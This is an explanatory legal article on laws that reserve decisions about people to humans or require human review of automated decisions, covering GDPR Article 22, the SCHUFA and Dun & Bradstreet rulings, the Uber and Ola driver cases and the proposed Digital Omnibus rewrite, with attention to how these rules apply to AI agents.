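# Laws that reserve decisions to humans or require human review of automated decisions

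## What these laws require and the forms they take

Laws in Europe, the United States and Australia limit how far companies and public authorities may leave decisions about people to machines. Some reserve certain decisions for humans, or for humans with a stated qualification. Others let a machine decide but entitle the person affected to ask a human to review the case. Legislators wrote many of these rules with scoring and sorting programs in mind, but the rules now also have to fit AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks and can open files, send letters and change records as well as answer questions.

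Suppose a health insurer uses such an agent to handle requests for treatment, and a surgeon asks the insurer to pay for a back operation. The agent fetches the patient's records, compares them with the insurer's criteria and arrives at a refusal. It has access to the letter template and the claims system, so it could send the refusal itself. Whether the law allows that depends on which part of the work the agent would be doing. Preparing a decision means gathering and ordering the material. Recommending means proposing an outcome that someone else may adopt or reject. Deciding means settling the outcome that the insurer will act on. Carrying out the decision means sending the letter and changing the record.

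Human staff usually leave a separate record of each of these activities: a memo, a signature, an outgoing letter. An agent can merge the last two. If no person has settled the matter when the letter goes out, sending it was the decision, whatever the insurer's workflow calls that step. Bygrave (2000) similarly argued in *Minding the machine*, a study of the EU's first rule on automated decisions, that a process an organisation calls a plan or advice can still be a decision, provided it binds its maker to some degree, so that the maker is likely to act on it. Leaving things as they are can also count. Bygrave's example is an employer that gives applicants a psychological test and then offers none of them a job. By the same reasoning, an agent that lets the surgeon's request lapse unanswered may have decided it.

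Recommending can be hard to separate from deciding. AUSPUBLAW's *reason giving without reasoners* (2025), a post on an Australian public law blog, discusses a tool Nevada planned for contested unemployment claims. The tool would use hearing transcripts and evidence to recommend that the state approve, deny or modify a claim, and a human referee would then sign or revise the ruling. The referee would formally make the decision, but the state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes, and the department would investigate whenever a referee disagreed with the tool. Because five minutes leaves little time to read a transcript and disagreeing creates more work than signing, a referee may rubber-stamp the recommendation, signing it without examining the case.

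*AllotNet* (2026) presents a system for distributing humanitarian aid that may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone on its own. Some legal rules likewise restrict only unfavourable decisions. Bygrave thought it extremely doubtful that the EU's first rule on automated decisions covered those with purely beneficial effects. An insurer's automated agent may therefore face one rule when it approves an operation and another when it refuses.

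### Five forms of rule

The strictest rules require a qualified human to make the decision, rather than review one already made. Under California's 2024 law on insurers, for example, only a licensed health professional may deny a treatment for lack of medical necessity, meaning that the patient does not clinically need it. An AI agent must therefore stop before issuing such a denial.

A second kind of law bans solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement, with some exceptions. The best-known example is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An ordinary employee can provide the human involvement, but must step in before the outcome is final, understand the case and have the power to decide otherwise. Where an exception applies, the person affected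 still has some protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

Other laws let a machine decide and provide for human review only afterwards, usually when the person affected asks. From January 2027, Colorado will let consumers who receive an adverse decision on matters such as work, credit or health care request "meaningful human review and reconsideration", to the extent commercially reasonable. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on how law can interrupt AI systems, argues that this design suits someone contesting a loan or a grade, who wants the decision revisited and gains nothing from halting the model. The argument is weaker for a patient denied a back operation, who has to wait during the review and gets no review without asking for one.

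A duty of oversight requires a person to monitor an automated system while it runs and be able to step in, but not to review each decision. The EU's AI Act imposes such a duty in Article 14 for the systems it classes as high-risk. *AllotNet* notes that these include systems that evaluate, for public authorities, who is eligible for essential public assistance. The person overseeing such a system may never open a given applicant's file.

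Some laws implicitly reserve decisions to humans by assuming a human decision-maker without mentioning machines. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, finds two such reservations in American constitutional law. The Sixth Amendment guarantees a jury in criminal trials, and if a judge may not take the jury's place, a machine hardly can. Due process, the guarantee of fair procedure, requires some kind of hearing before certain state decisions, and Huq doubts that a "hearing" makes sense without a natural person who listens to the arguments or reads them. The stage at which a human must take part is a matter of interpretation. A jury has to reach the verdict itself, while a hearing requires someone to hear or read the arguments before the ruling.

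The paper *The right to human decision* sorts proposals for such a right by whether they let the affected person contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, opt out in favour of a human, or have machines excluded from certain decisions. Opting out does not fit neatly into the five forms, because the human enters before the decision but only for people who ask in time. The paper counts the African Union, Canada, China, the EU and the United States among those that have endorsed some right of this kind, mostly without much public notice. Much of that endorsement is in ethics guidelines rather than enforceable statutes.

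The effect of these laws depends heavily on whether a human is involved before the decision or after it. Involvement beforehand covers everyone, including people who would never complain, and the human sees the case while it is still undecided. Review afterwards covers only people who ask for it, and to change the outcome the reviewer has to reverse a decision that a colleague's system made and the organisation may already have acted on. But an insurer with a million requests a year can review a few thousand refusals far more cheaply than it can have a doctor assess every request.

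Huq argues that a right to a human decision can only be about timing. Humans choose a program's architecture, select and label its training data, tune it and maintain the machines it runs on, so every decision involves some human influence. If that influence were enough, the right would guarantee nothing. He concludes that the right must call for "ex post" human judgment, meaning judgment after the program has classified a particular person. This covers both an employee who checks a recommendation before it becomes final and a reviewer who reopens a finished case. Twenty years earlier, Bygrave faced the same problem in interpreting the word "solely" and resolved it in a similar way. He considers a decision solely automated when nobody exercises real influence on its outcome. A decision signed by a person still qualifies if neither that person nor anyone else actively assessed the result first.

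### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

An early example is Article 2 of France's data protection law of January 1978, which barred any court decision involving an appraisal of human conduct from resting on automatic processing that described the person's profile or personality. Another clause extended the restriction to administrative decisions. As Huq translates it, the clause on courts omits the word "solely", so even a judge who carefully read a machine-made profile before basing a ruling on it would have broken the law.

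Few countries followed France until the EU adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995. Article 15 required member states to pass laws giving people a right against certain decisions. The right covered decisions that had legal effects for a person or affected them significantly, and that rested solely on automated processing of data meant to evaluate aspects of the person, such as performance at work, creditworthiness or conduct. Because of the word "solely", the right depended on whether any human was involved between the processing and the result, whereas the French clause on courts had restricted what a decision could rest on.

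Article 15 had little effect, and *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes it as a dead letter. Member states could implement it as a right that people had to invoke, so automated decisions continued where nobody invoked it. On Bygrave's reading, people who did invoke it got a critical review of the criteria behind the decision, but the organisation did not have to change those criteria. Huq identified only one ruling that touched on the right, a German one that placed credit-scoring systems outside the rule. The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018. It binds companies and authorities directly and carries heavy fines. In *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, Mendoza and Bygrave (2017) judged that its Article 22 offered stronger protection on its face.

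### The reasons for a human

Bygrave traces Article 15 to concerns that the European Commission raised while the directive was in draft. One was that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and lose the chance to be heard when an institution judges them by their "data shadow" alone. The Commission also feared that officials would feel less responsible for their decisions, because a computer's result looks objective and incontrovertible and a human may give it too much weight, a tendency that researchers call automation bias. This second concern is about accountability, since somebody should answer for the outcome and not blame the computer.

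Bygrave also appeals to dignity, and suggests that being judged by a machine may, at least in some circumstances, be insulting enough to count as a significant effect. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) likewise draws on dignity when it calls for humans to make, or at least review, the final decisions in fields such as credit, health care, employment and criminal justice.

Huq illustrates the argument from accuracy in unusual cases with a well-known story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and she lost her claim to federal housing assistance. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it.

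These reasons do not all support the same rule. Review on request might have been enough for Taylor. A person who wants to be heard needs a human who has not yet decided. Accountability requires a named decision-maker from the start, which reserving the decision to a human provides. Dignity is the hardest to turn into a procedure, because a tired official with five minutes per file may violate a person's dignity as much as a program would.

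### Huq's objection

Huq examines several justifications, including accuracy, dignity and the chance to be heard, and finds that none supports a general right to a human decision. He discusses only the state, when it hands out benefits or uses coercion, but most of his reasoning also applies to private insurers.

Huq first argues that the law does not promise anyone a correct result, only a procedure that keeps errors acceptably rare across all cases. Machine learning often errs less than people do on predictions with plenty of past data. One study he cites estimated that machine-led decisions at arraignments for domestic violence could cut repeat offending from 20% to 10%. Adding human review may make decisions worse. When probation officers overrode a risk-assessment tool, the accuracy of the whole system fell. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that the federal sentencing guidelines, which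 Huq treats as a very simple algorithm, were no longer binding on judges. Sentencing differences between judges then grew sharply and in some jurisdictions almost doubled.

Huq objects to limiting human review to people whom the machine has refused, because those who appeal will not be only the people it got wrong. Money, education and confidence predict who appeals, and the reviewer will have no easy way to tell true stories from false ones. In a welfare programme, every refusal that the reviewer wrongly reverses also sends money to someone who is not entitled to it. If the computer program ignores a fact that matters, Huq thinks it is better to repair the program for everybody. On dignity, he argues that a stranger who sums up your failings in a hurried interview can humiliate you more than an impersonal program. In place of a right to a human decision, he tentatively proposes a right to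 a "well-calibrated machine decision", one that rests on sound data and respects due process, privacy and equality.

*A Right to a Better Decision*, in The Regulatory Review, calls for better decisions, whether by humans or machines, and suggests that public preferences may in time shift towards machines. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) dispute the premise that human judgment is so flawed that a machine must be an improvement. They argue that decisions about people involve special moral and emotional considerations that comparisons of human and machine judgment leave out.

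Huq's case against human review is strongest for after-the-fact checks on high-volume predictions, which is where his evidence comes from. A probation officer who second-guesses a risk score often has little to add, but an insurer's doctor can phone the surgeon and learn something that is not in the file, so the findings on probation may not apply to insurance. Huq also would not let machines decide questions with an ethical component or, given the tools of 2020, questions of cause and effect. He cites a study of hip replacements in which the software could predict which patients would live long enough to benefit but could not estimate how much the surgery would help them. Medical necessity is largely a question of how much a treatment would help, so by his own criteria the refused back operation was a poor candidate for a machine decision.

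Huq thought that the limit on causal questions might disappear within a decade. He was writing about programs that sort people by patterns in past cases, whereas an agent that can read a patient's letter can consider circumstances its designers didn't foresee. That weakens the claim that only a human can hear someone out. It does less to weaken the argument from accountability, which is not among the four groups of reasons Huq examines. An insurer can discipline a doctor who signs a bad refusal, and a licensing board can take away the doctor's licence, but neither can do anything equivalent to an agent. This remains a reason to reserve some refusals to a licensed person even if the agent makes fewer mistakes.

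## Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA credit-score ruling

Article 22 is the European rule that an AI agent working on people's files is most likely to encounter. Its first paragraph gives a person "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for that person or "similarly significantly affects" them. The other three paragraphs contain the exceptions, the safeguards and a limit on the use of sensitive data. The GDPR calls the person the "data subject" and uses "controller" for the organisation that decides why and how to use the data.

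The Court of Justice of the EU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22(1) applies only when there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and its effects are legal or similarly significant.

### The wording, clause by clause

The GDPR does not define "decision". Under Recital 71, in its explanatory preamble, a decision "may include a measure", and the examples given are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. The label an organisation puts on an outcome therefore matters little, as was also the case on Bygrave's reading of the 1995 directive.

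Much of the argument about Article 22 concerns the word "solely". The main guidance comes from the Article 29 Working Party, the body of national data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board. In its guidelines on automated decisions, revised in February 2018, it warned that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The person who oversees the decision needs the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. This is close to Bygrave's test of real influence. The guidelines do not bind courts, and judges have had to decide how much involvement is enough in individual disputes, including those that drivers brought against Uber and Ola in the Netherlands.

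A decision has legal effects when it changes someone's rights, as when a landlord's system ends a lease or a benefits office's system stops a payment. The phrase "similarly significantly affects" extends the rule to decisions that don't change a person's legal position. For example, the rule covers the refused credit application in recital 71, even though nobody has a legal right to a loan from a particular bank.

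Paragraph 2 allows solely automated decisions in three situations. One is that the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. Under the strict reading of "necessary" in the 2018 guidelines, a controller could not rely on this exception if an effective and less intrusive method was available. An employer could rely on it, however, if it received tens of thousands of applications for a job and could not practically find suitable candidates without first sifting them by machine.

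A controller may also fully automate a decision if EU or member state law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards. Recital 71 gives monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as an example. The remaining exception is the person's explicit consent, which must be freely given. That is hard to show when someone needs the job or the loan and the organisation offers no other way to apply.

When an automated decision is allowed because it is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented, Article 22(3) obliges the controller to give that person at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards, and the Court held that they must include at least the same rights. Recital 71 adds a right to an explanation and advises against solely automated decisions about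 children.

Paragraph 4 prohibits solely automated decisions based on special categories of data, even where one of the three exceptions applies. These categories include health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. Such decisions are allowed only if the person has explicitly consented to the use of the data or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest, and both cases require suitable safeguards.

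A European insurer whose agent refused the back operation would be subject to this limit. A refusal on medical grounds rests on health data, so the insurance contract would not be enough to justify the automated decision, even if automation were necessary. Other organisations may meet the limit by accident. A conventional credit model uses a fixed set of fields, and its designers can leave health out, but an agent that reads whole documents may find a letter in which an applicant explains that she missed three payments during cancer treatment. If the agent weighs that letter, even in her favour, the lender has to ask whether its decision now rests on health data.

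### Ban or right to object

Article 22 is worded as a right, and lawyers disagreed for years about how it worked. Some held that a person has to invoke it, and that until then the organisation may automate the decision. Others held that the article prohibits solely automated decisions outside the three exceptions, whether or not anyone complains. Suppose a lender's system refuses 10,000 people without a valid exception, and 40 of them object. On the first reading, the lender has to address 40 decisions. On the second, it has broken the law 10,000 times, and a regulator can act before anyone objects.

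There was a case for reading Article 22 as a right that people have to exercise. The text uses the word "right", and the article is in the GDPR's chapter on the rights of data subjects, next to other rights that people must invoke. Member states had also been free to implement the 1995 directive this way.

The structure of the article points to a ban, though. If people were unprotected until they objected, a controller would have little reason to obtain their explicit consent beforehand. The safeguards would also make little sense. A person who falls under an exception can demand human intervention, which is roughly what anyone else would get by objecting, so the exceptions would hardly change anyone's position. In 2018 the Working Party read the first paragraph as a general prohibition.

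The Court agreed in December 2023 that Article 22(1) is "a prohibition in principle", which applies even if the person affected does not invoke it. It gave brief reasons, citing the opinion of its Advocate General, who proposes a solution to the judges, and noting that Article 22(2) and recital 71 authorise automated decisions only in the listed cases. The ruling settles the question for national courts in the EU. An organisation that runs an agent therefore needs to have an exception in place before the agent makes such a decision, and handling complaints afterwards does not make up for a missing one.

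### The refused loan and the score

The ruling came out of a dispute about SCHUFA, a private German company that tells lenders and other businesses how creditworthy a consumer is. SCHUFA assigns the consumer to a group of people with comparable characteristics and uses that group's past behavior to calculate a score, which is the probability that the consumer will, for example, repay a loan.

A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the erasure of some entries that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors it had used and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions about contracts.

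OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected it in June 2020. She appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, whose judges doubted that a scoring company could avoid Article 22 so easily. They asked the EU Court whether producing a score can itself be an automated decision when someone else "draws strongly" on it in deciding about a contract.

In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 where the score "plays a determining role" in the granting of credit. The Court reasoned that the word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that the calculation was profiling, the GDPR's term for using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict things about a person. The Court also concluded that the score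 significantly affects the consumer, relying on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank which receives an insufficient score refuses the loan in almost all cases.

The judges applied the word "solely" to the making of the score, in which no human took part. They did not ask whether a loan officer had examined OQ's application before the bank turned her down. What the loan officer did matters only as evidence of how strongly the bank relied on SCHUFA's score.

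The Court read the article this broadly mainly because a narrower reading would have left a gap in legal protection. If the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, a person in OQ's position could not demand an explanation of the scoring from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have taken an automated decision. She could perhaps demand one from the bank, but the bank generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The Court saw a risk that organisations would circumvent Article 22 by dividing the work in this way.

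The ruling depends heavily on its facts. A Verfassungsblog commentary (2023), published a week later, pointed out that the score becomes a decision because of a factual finding. The threshold for treating a score as a decision is also imprecise. The judgment refers at different points to a third party that "draws strongly" on the score, to a "determining role" and to refusals in "almost all cases", which need not mean the same thing. A lender that refuses 60% of applicants with low scores may well draw strongly on the score without the score determining the outcome.

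A high refusal rate among applicants with low scores does not by itself prove much about how heavily a lender relies on the score. A careful underwriter who read every file might also refuse nearly everyone with a very low score, because most of them could not afford the loan. A better test would be how often the lender follows the file when it conflicts with the score. The judgment does not require this test, since the Wiesbaden court had already found that banks relied strongly on the scores.

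### What the ruling means for whoever produces the score

Scoring of this kind is now unlawful unless one of the exceptions covers it. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, writes that in practice the duties of Article 22 now fall on the credit agency as well as the lender.

An agency will struggle to find an exception because it usually has no contract with the consumer and has not asked for explicit consent. The contract exception refers to a contract with "a data controller", not "the" controller, so an agency could argue that the consumer's loan contract with the bank is enough. It would still have to show that its score is necessary for that contract. In OQ's case, the Wiesbaden court saw only one possible basis for an exception, a provision of German data protection law that regulates credit scores. That provision permits the use of a score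 only under certain conditions, for instance that the data are demonstrably relevant to the prediction and are not exclusively addresses.

The Wiesbaden judges had serious doubts about this provision, because it regulates how businesses use scores and not how agencies produce them. The EU Court left the question to them, but required that the national law provide for human intervention and the other safeguards, and that the scoring comply with the GDPR's general principles. A national law also may not prescribe a fixed result for weighing the interests of agencies against those of consumers. If the German provision failed these tests, SCHUFA would have no legal basis for its scoring and would be breaching the prohibition.

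The ruling also raises the question of who must provide human intervention. Article 22 provides for intervention "on the part of the controller", which for the score is the credit agency. An agency employee can correct the data or revise the score but cannot grant the loan. Only the bank can reverse a refusal, and the consumer has a right to human intervention there only if the bank's decision was also solely automated. Someone with a wrongly low score may have to get it corrected by the agency and then apply to the bank again.

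### The explanation owed

The next major ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), dealt with what a person can find out about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a company that rates creditworthiness. Despite the small sum, the Austrian authorities treated the assessment as an automated decision under Article 22, and the Court of Justice of the EU answered their questions on that basis.

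CK had already won in Austria, where a federal court found in 2019 that the company had not given her "meaningful information about the logic involved", which Article 15 of the GDPR guarantees to people subject to automated decisions. About that logic, she had learned only that the company gave equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. When she tried to enforce the judgment, the city of Vienna decided that the company had done enough. The information she had received also suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the operator had refused her because it was supposedly too poor for €10 a month.

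A court in Vienna appointed an expert to say what information CK should receive. His list included the data used for each factor, the mathematical formula, the value each factor had received in her case, and the intervals within which different data led to the same value. He also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

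The Court confirmed that people have a right to an explanation and defined it by its purpose, which is to let them understand the reasons for a decision so that they can give their side or contest it. The controller must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how. It must do this even if its system is complicated. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard.

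The judges suggested that it might be enough for the company to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. Someone who learns that she would have got the contract with one fewer unpaid bill can check whether the bill is really hers. If she learns that her postcode made the difference, she might instead object to the company using it.

A company can no longer refuse access just by claiming a trade secret. It has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to data about other people, such as the comparison scores on the expert's list. An Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would reveal a business secret was incompatible with the GDPR. SCHUFA told OQ that secrecy prevented it from naming the factors, a claim that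 would have to go through the same procedure today.

The words "actually applied" set a demanding standard for an agent built on a language model. Such an agent can write a fluent explanation of any refusal, but that explanation is also generated text and may not match what produced the result. It is more reliable to vary the data. A lender can rerun the same file with one fact changed, repeating the test if the results fluctuate, and report which changes turn a refusal into an approval. To do this, it must have kept the file, the instructions and the version of the model as they were when it made the decision.

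Article 15 guarantees meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision "at least" for decisions covered by Article 22. If a loan officer really considers the application and gives the score some weight, the applicant may have no right to that information, even though she would want to know about the score just as much. An organisation that involves a human in this way avoids the ban and may also owe less of an explanation. The SCHUFA ruling reduces this problem where the human relies strongly on the score, but does not remove it.

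### Early filters

Many decisions are made in several steps, some by machines and some by people. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, examined how poorly Article 22 fits such processes. The central problem they identify is that an early automated filter can settle the outcome for some people while a human decides about the rest.

An employer might receive 1,000 applications, of which an automated agent rejects 800 and a recruiter carefully reads the other 200 and invites 20 people. The employer can honestly say that a human makes its hiring decisions, because this is true for the 200 applications the recruiter read. No human saw the other 800, so whether the process is solely automated depends on which applicants are being considered.

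Article 22 protects an individual against a decision that affects "him or her", which favours looking at each person separately. For the 800 applicants the filter rejected, its output was the only decision. A court would not need SCHUFA to reach that result, because no human step followed that could make the filter merely preparatory. The employer would have to rely on an exception, perhaps the one for contracts, which the Working Party's example of tens of thousands of applications might support. A thousand applications would be a weaker case, because a few recruiters could read them in a couple of weeks.

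Article 22 is harder to apply if the agent ranks people instead of rejecting them. Suppose it ranks all 1,000 applications by merit and the recruiter, who has one day, reads from the top and stops at number 60. The agent has rejected nobody, and the recruiter was free to read further, but the applicant in position 700 had no realistic chance. SCHUFA helps here because the Court treated an output that others rely on strongly as a decision. However, that case involved three parties, and the Court was concerned that the one who decides lacks the relevant information. An employer that runs its own agent has that information, so a court might see less need to treat the ranking as a separate decision. It could reach a similar result by finding that no human took part in the decision on number 700.

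Binns and Veale also asked whether the filter significantly affects everyone it could have excluded, or only those it did exclude. If only actual exclusion counts, the employer cannot know whether Article 22 applies to an applicant until the filter has run, yet it has to inform applicants about automated decisions when it collects their data. In practice, the employer has to assume that the article covers everyone who goes through the filter.

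The score in OQ's case worked much like such a filter. The Wiesbaden court found that an insufficient score nearly always led to a refusal, but it did not find that a good score guaranteed a loan. The automated score therefore decided the outcome for applicants below the line, while the bank may have made a real assessment of those above it.

Under the SCHUFA ruling, an agent that scores or filters people for someone else may itself be making automated decisions, depending on how heavily the recipient relies on its output. If a recruitment firm's agent rates candidates from 1 to 100 and the employers who receive the ratings interview almost nobody below 70, the firm is probably taking automated decisions itself. It then needs its own exception under Article 22(2), a person who can reconsider a rating, and an explanation for candidates who ask. Stating in its terms that the ratings are only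 advice will not help much, since SCHUFA had also said that its partners made the decisions.

The legal status of a rating depends on what the firm's clients do with it. The same number may be a decision when an employer relies on it, but only information when an employer reads the applications. The firm can reduce its uncertainty by asking clients how often they depart from the ratings. It could also send employers a summary of the evidence without a number, although a summary that leaves out a candidate's best job can settle the outcome just as a low rating can.

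This applies differently to a supplier that only runs the software on the employer's instructions. Under the GDPR, the supplier is a processor, and the employer remains the controller responsible for the decision. SCHUFA, by contrast, was a controller that passed its results to another controller. If one company's agent rates a person and another company's agent acts on the rating, both companies may be taking solely automated decisions, and each would have to involve a human.

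### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws that it presented as simplification. The package would replace the first two paragraphs of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a marked-up version of the draft, sets out the wording. The new article no longer mentions a right, and under it a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only in the three situations that are already exceptions.

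The draft would also change the contract exception so that a solely automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if the organisation could have reached it another way. Under the accompanying recital, an organisation may use a machine even though a human could have taken the decision, but if several automated solutions are equally effective, it should choose the least intrusive one.

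In *Beyond Simplification*, its paper on the Omnibus, the European network of digital rights organisations EDRi objects to both changes. It argues that turning a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions would make automated decisions look generally acceptable. This seems to be the weaker of its objections. As long as the word "only" stays in, such decisions remain forbidden outside the three situations, and without the word "right", nobody could still claim that the ban applies only if people object. EDRi may be correct about how the new wording would look, but the legal effect would be small.

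EDRi maintains that necessity has been an objective test, under which automation must be indispensable to the contract and not merely cheaper or faster. Under the draft's change to this test, a company could design its service around automated decisions and then cite that design as proof that it needs them. EDRi expects this to affect recruitment, credit and insurance in particular, where companies can always argue that their scale requires automation.

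The Commission has a point, because a test that no human could have taken the decision would, if read literally, leave the contract exception almost empty. People were granting loans long before computers existed. But the existing guidelines ask only whether an effective and less intrusive method is available, which could allow an employer with tens of thousands of applicants to automate, but not one with fifty. The recital would limit the comparison to automated methods, so a human decision would no longer count as an alternative. A lender could then automate all its small loans under the contract exception, leaving applicants with the safeguards of paragraph 3. In such cases, Article 22 would require human involvement only after the decision, and only if the applicant asked for it.

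EDRi fears that this later intervention would become a formality, because reviewers often have little time, limited access to information and little authority to change the outcome. The draft defines human intervention no more closely than the current text does. Paragraphs 3 and 4 would remain, including the limit on sensitive data, so the insurer still could not rely on the contract alone to refuse the back operation. Both paragraphs refer to a "paragraph 2" that the new version no longer contains, so the drafters will presumably have to correct those references.

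The EU's data protection authorities have a direct interest in the outcome because the draft departs from the strict view of necessity in the 2018 guidelines. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the package on 10 February 2026. Ten days later, the Council's Presidency circulated its compromise text for member states to discuss on 27 February. The Presidency reworked much of the package, including the provisions on research and abusive access requests, but added no new safeguard to Article 22. Its text does, however, bar companies that make automated decisions under the article from using a new exemption from the duty to inform people about the use of their data.

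The February text was a basis for discussion, and the member states agreed on a common position only on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a November summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, lists the main GDPR changes, which concern pseudonymised data, excessive requests, research, AI development and the reporting of data breaches.

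The European Parliament has to act next. Negotiations between the two institutions will start once its members have agreed on a position, according to The Brussels Times in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, and that may take a while. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by GDPR-OMNIBUS, a website that scores them on privacy. The privacy group noyb, cited by The Paypers in *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, says that most members of the centre-right European People's Party favour looser rules, while the centre-left wants to keep the current ones and far-right groups increasingly oppose the package. Until the institutions agree on a text and it takes effect, Article 22 remains as it has been since 2018, including the prohibition that the Court found in it. The UK, which kept its own copy of the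 article after leaving the EU, rewrote it in 2025.

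## The Uber and Ola driver rulings and the UK's 2025 rewrite of Article 22

A company accused of breaching Article 22 can defend itself by arguing that an employee looked at the machine's output before the company acted on it. SCHUFA could not use this defence because no human took part in calculating its scores. Uber could, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined it on 4 April 2023, in one of three linked judgments about drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In 2025 the UK made the same issue central to its own law by defining a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement".

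### What Uber's staff did with a fraud flag

Uber drivers get their work through an app, so they can no longer earn anything there once Uber deactivates their accounts. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the deactivation case, describes drivers who received a notice that Uber had closed their accounts because they had breached its terms by committing fraud. The drivers lost significant income, and nobody at Uber had contacted them personally.

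Uber's software flagged accounts that showed signs of fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, the company said that two members of its risk team then decided each case under internal protocols. The team worked in Kraków, while the drivers were in the UK and Portugal. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, which summarizes the first ruling, says both employees had to agree before Uber deactivated anyone. The lower court accepted this as human involvement, so the drivers lost on that point.

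On paper, Uber's process involved two employees who had written instructions and had to agree, but the Court of Appeal asked what they had done in practice. According to WageIndicator, Uber could not give examples of drivers its staff had contacted before a final decision, or figures for how often that happened. The judges found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in a translation from Fountain Court Chambers (2023), the chambers of Jacob Turner, a barrister who assisted the drivers. The deactivations were therefore solely automated decisions.

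Article 22 does not require a company to contact a driver before it decides, so the lack of contact mattered as evidence of how much the staff contributed. A driver whom the software flags for detours may have an innocent explanation, such as a closed road, and is often the only person who knows it. An employee who sees only the data behind the flag will usually find the flag convincing. If staff never look beyond that data, it is hard to see what their review adds.

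Only the company holds the records of its reviews, so in practice it bears the risk if they lack detail. Uber might have helped its defence by providing notes on individual cases, the time staff spent on each one, or the share of flags they dismissed. Dismissing one flag in four would clearly show that staff were making decisions, but if they dismissed none, a court could not tell whether the software was excellent or the staff were rubber-stamping. The ruling depends on the facts of Uber's case and leaves open the possibility that another company's two-person review could be genuine.

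### Pay, ratings and rides

The lower court had already ruled against Ola on automation in 2021, finding that the company's system for deducting money from drivers' pay made decisions with no human involved. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, told the UK Human Rights Blog (2021) that, to his knowledge, no court had previously found workers to be subject to automated decisions under Article 22.

According to WageIndicator, the drivers also asked Ola on appeal about its "fraud probability score", its earnings profiles and how it allocated journeys. They asked Uber how it matched drivers with passengers in batches, set prices upfront and averaged customer ratings. Lomas (2023), in *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola*, reported that the court's list of automated decisions included assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and calculating fraud probability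 scores, as well as the deactivations. Human involvement was hardly an issue for rides and prices, because no employee could assess each trip. The fraud score is the more interesting item, because a score by itself has no effect on a driver. Eight months later, the EU Court took a similar view of SCHUFA's scores.

*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on all three judgments, finds that the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information, with major consequences for the much-debated right to an explanation. The deactivated drivers had gone to court for information, so the finding that the decisions were automated mainly strengthened their claim to know why Uber had closed their accounts. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) notes that Uber could not withhold relevant information as a trade secret.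 In October 2023 Uber incurred a penalty of €584,000 for failing to comply.

### The fine for suspending first

The Dutch Data Protection Authority separately investigated Uber's deactivations after a French human rights association complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, and in August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that cooperated on the case, Uber temporarily deactivated drivers it suspected of fraud and temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

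Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that it did not permanently deactivate suspected fraudsters without human review, that temporary suspensions were usually brief, and that drivers could dispute them. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber is appealing.

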